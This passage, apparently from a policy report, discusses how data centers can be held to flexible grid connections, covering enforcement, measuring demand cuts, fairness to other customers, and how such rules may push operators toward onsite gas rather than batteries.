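If a planner cancels a power station because a data center has promised to cut its draw, that promise has to hold even on the evening when the grid is under the most strain in a decade. A data center that cuts 40 megawatts for three hours gives up almost $1.4 million in revenue at the rate for busy inference. If the fine for ignoring the order is $500,000 and the data center has no batteries or generators, its operator will be tempted to pay the fine. Either penalties have to exceed the value of the computing, or the grid company needs a switch that it controls, like the one in Senate Bill 6.

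Measuring the cut is difficult too. If a site with a 100-megawatt connection says it has reduced its draw by 30 megawatts, the grid operator has to know what it would have drawn otherwise. The site may have been running at 70 megawatts all week, in which case it cut nothing. A ceiling on total draw, such as 60 megawatts, avoids this problem because the meter shows whether the site stayed under it. For the same reason, a ceiling suits planners better than a promised percentage cut.

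Utilities also need a common way to describe what they are buying. In March 2026, EPRI released a framework that sorts large customers into five classes by how much notice they need, how fast and how far they can cut their use of grid power, how long and how often they can do so, and when the cut is available. The framework does not prescribe a technology, so a data center with a battery and one with a gas engine might both qualify for the same class.

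Strict enforcement will probably push operators toward onsite power, because they know a generator's capacity in advance and can test it. Software can reduce computing quickly, but the size of the reduction depends on which jobs are running at the time.

### Is it fair to other customers?

Energy UK's *response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) warns that giving data centers priority on a crowded network could divert resources from upgrades that renewable projects and other customers need. The trade body expects data centers to account for 12% of Britain's electricity demand by 2050 and wants the government to treat them as major participants in the energy system.

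Non-firm connections answer part of this objection because they use grid capacity that would otherwise be empty for most of the year. But a factory or hospital in the same queue might also accept occasional cuts in return for an earlier connection date. If only data centers are offered that option, the objection still applies. Agora's proposal is fairer because it would let any new customer choose a flexible agreement.

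Data center operators object that rules such as Senate Bill 6 place the heaviest duties on new customers, although an older data center of the same size strains the grid just as much. Regulators can set conditions before connecting a customer, but would have to reopen contracts to change the terms later. Relief therefore grows only as fast as new data centers open, and existing clusters stay largely as they are.

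### Rules that favor gas

A rule that requires a data center to supply its own power on demand, for as long as the grid needs it, favors gas in practice because batteries run down. BloombergNEF finds that many American regions set no sustainability conditions, so developers can invest in a new gas plant to connect faster. Ireland's rules are also likely to encourage gas, although the renewable requirement offsets part of the effect over the year.

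Non-firm connections can have the same result when power is cut often. Brijs and colleagues find that load shifting, batteries and renewables alone rarely replace the missing power in congested areas. They add that many new onsite gas plants could require investment in the gas network, so a policy meant to avoid new power lines might lead to new pipelines.

Gas plants run for 20 to 30 years, and the Green Software Foundation worries that a data center connecting with one today may still depend on it when Britain's carbon limits are much tighter. It proposes that regulators favor load shifting first, then batteries, then fuels such as biogas and renewable diesel. Fossil generation would be a last resort, with a compulsory date for replacing it.

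Brown (2026) argues in *Bring Your Own Power* that clean generation brought by data centers is also the fastest, cheapest and most reliable option. That is plausible for solar panels and batteries that cover a few hours in a sunny region, but much less so for a week of cold, calm weather in northern Europe. To be plausible there, the grid would need to supply most of the power, or the data center would need a clean plant that can run on demand.

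Evolved Energy Research found that the cheapest mix of equipment for a data center depends on the hours it spends off the grid, so the exact wording of a rule can determine what developers buy. A four-hour battery could cover Agora's 131 hours if they were spread over 33 evenings, but not if they came in a single freeze lasting more than five days. If a region's usual problem is the evening peak, the regulator can limit each cut to four hours and let batteries compete with gas. If the region also needs help during long freezes, the regulator can allow gas generators for those events and cap their running hours for the rest of the year.
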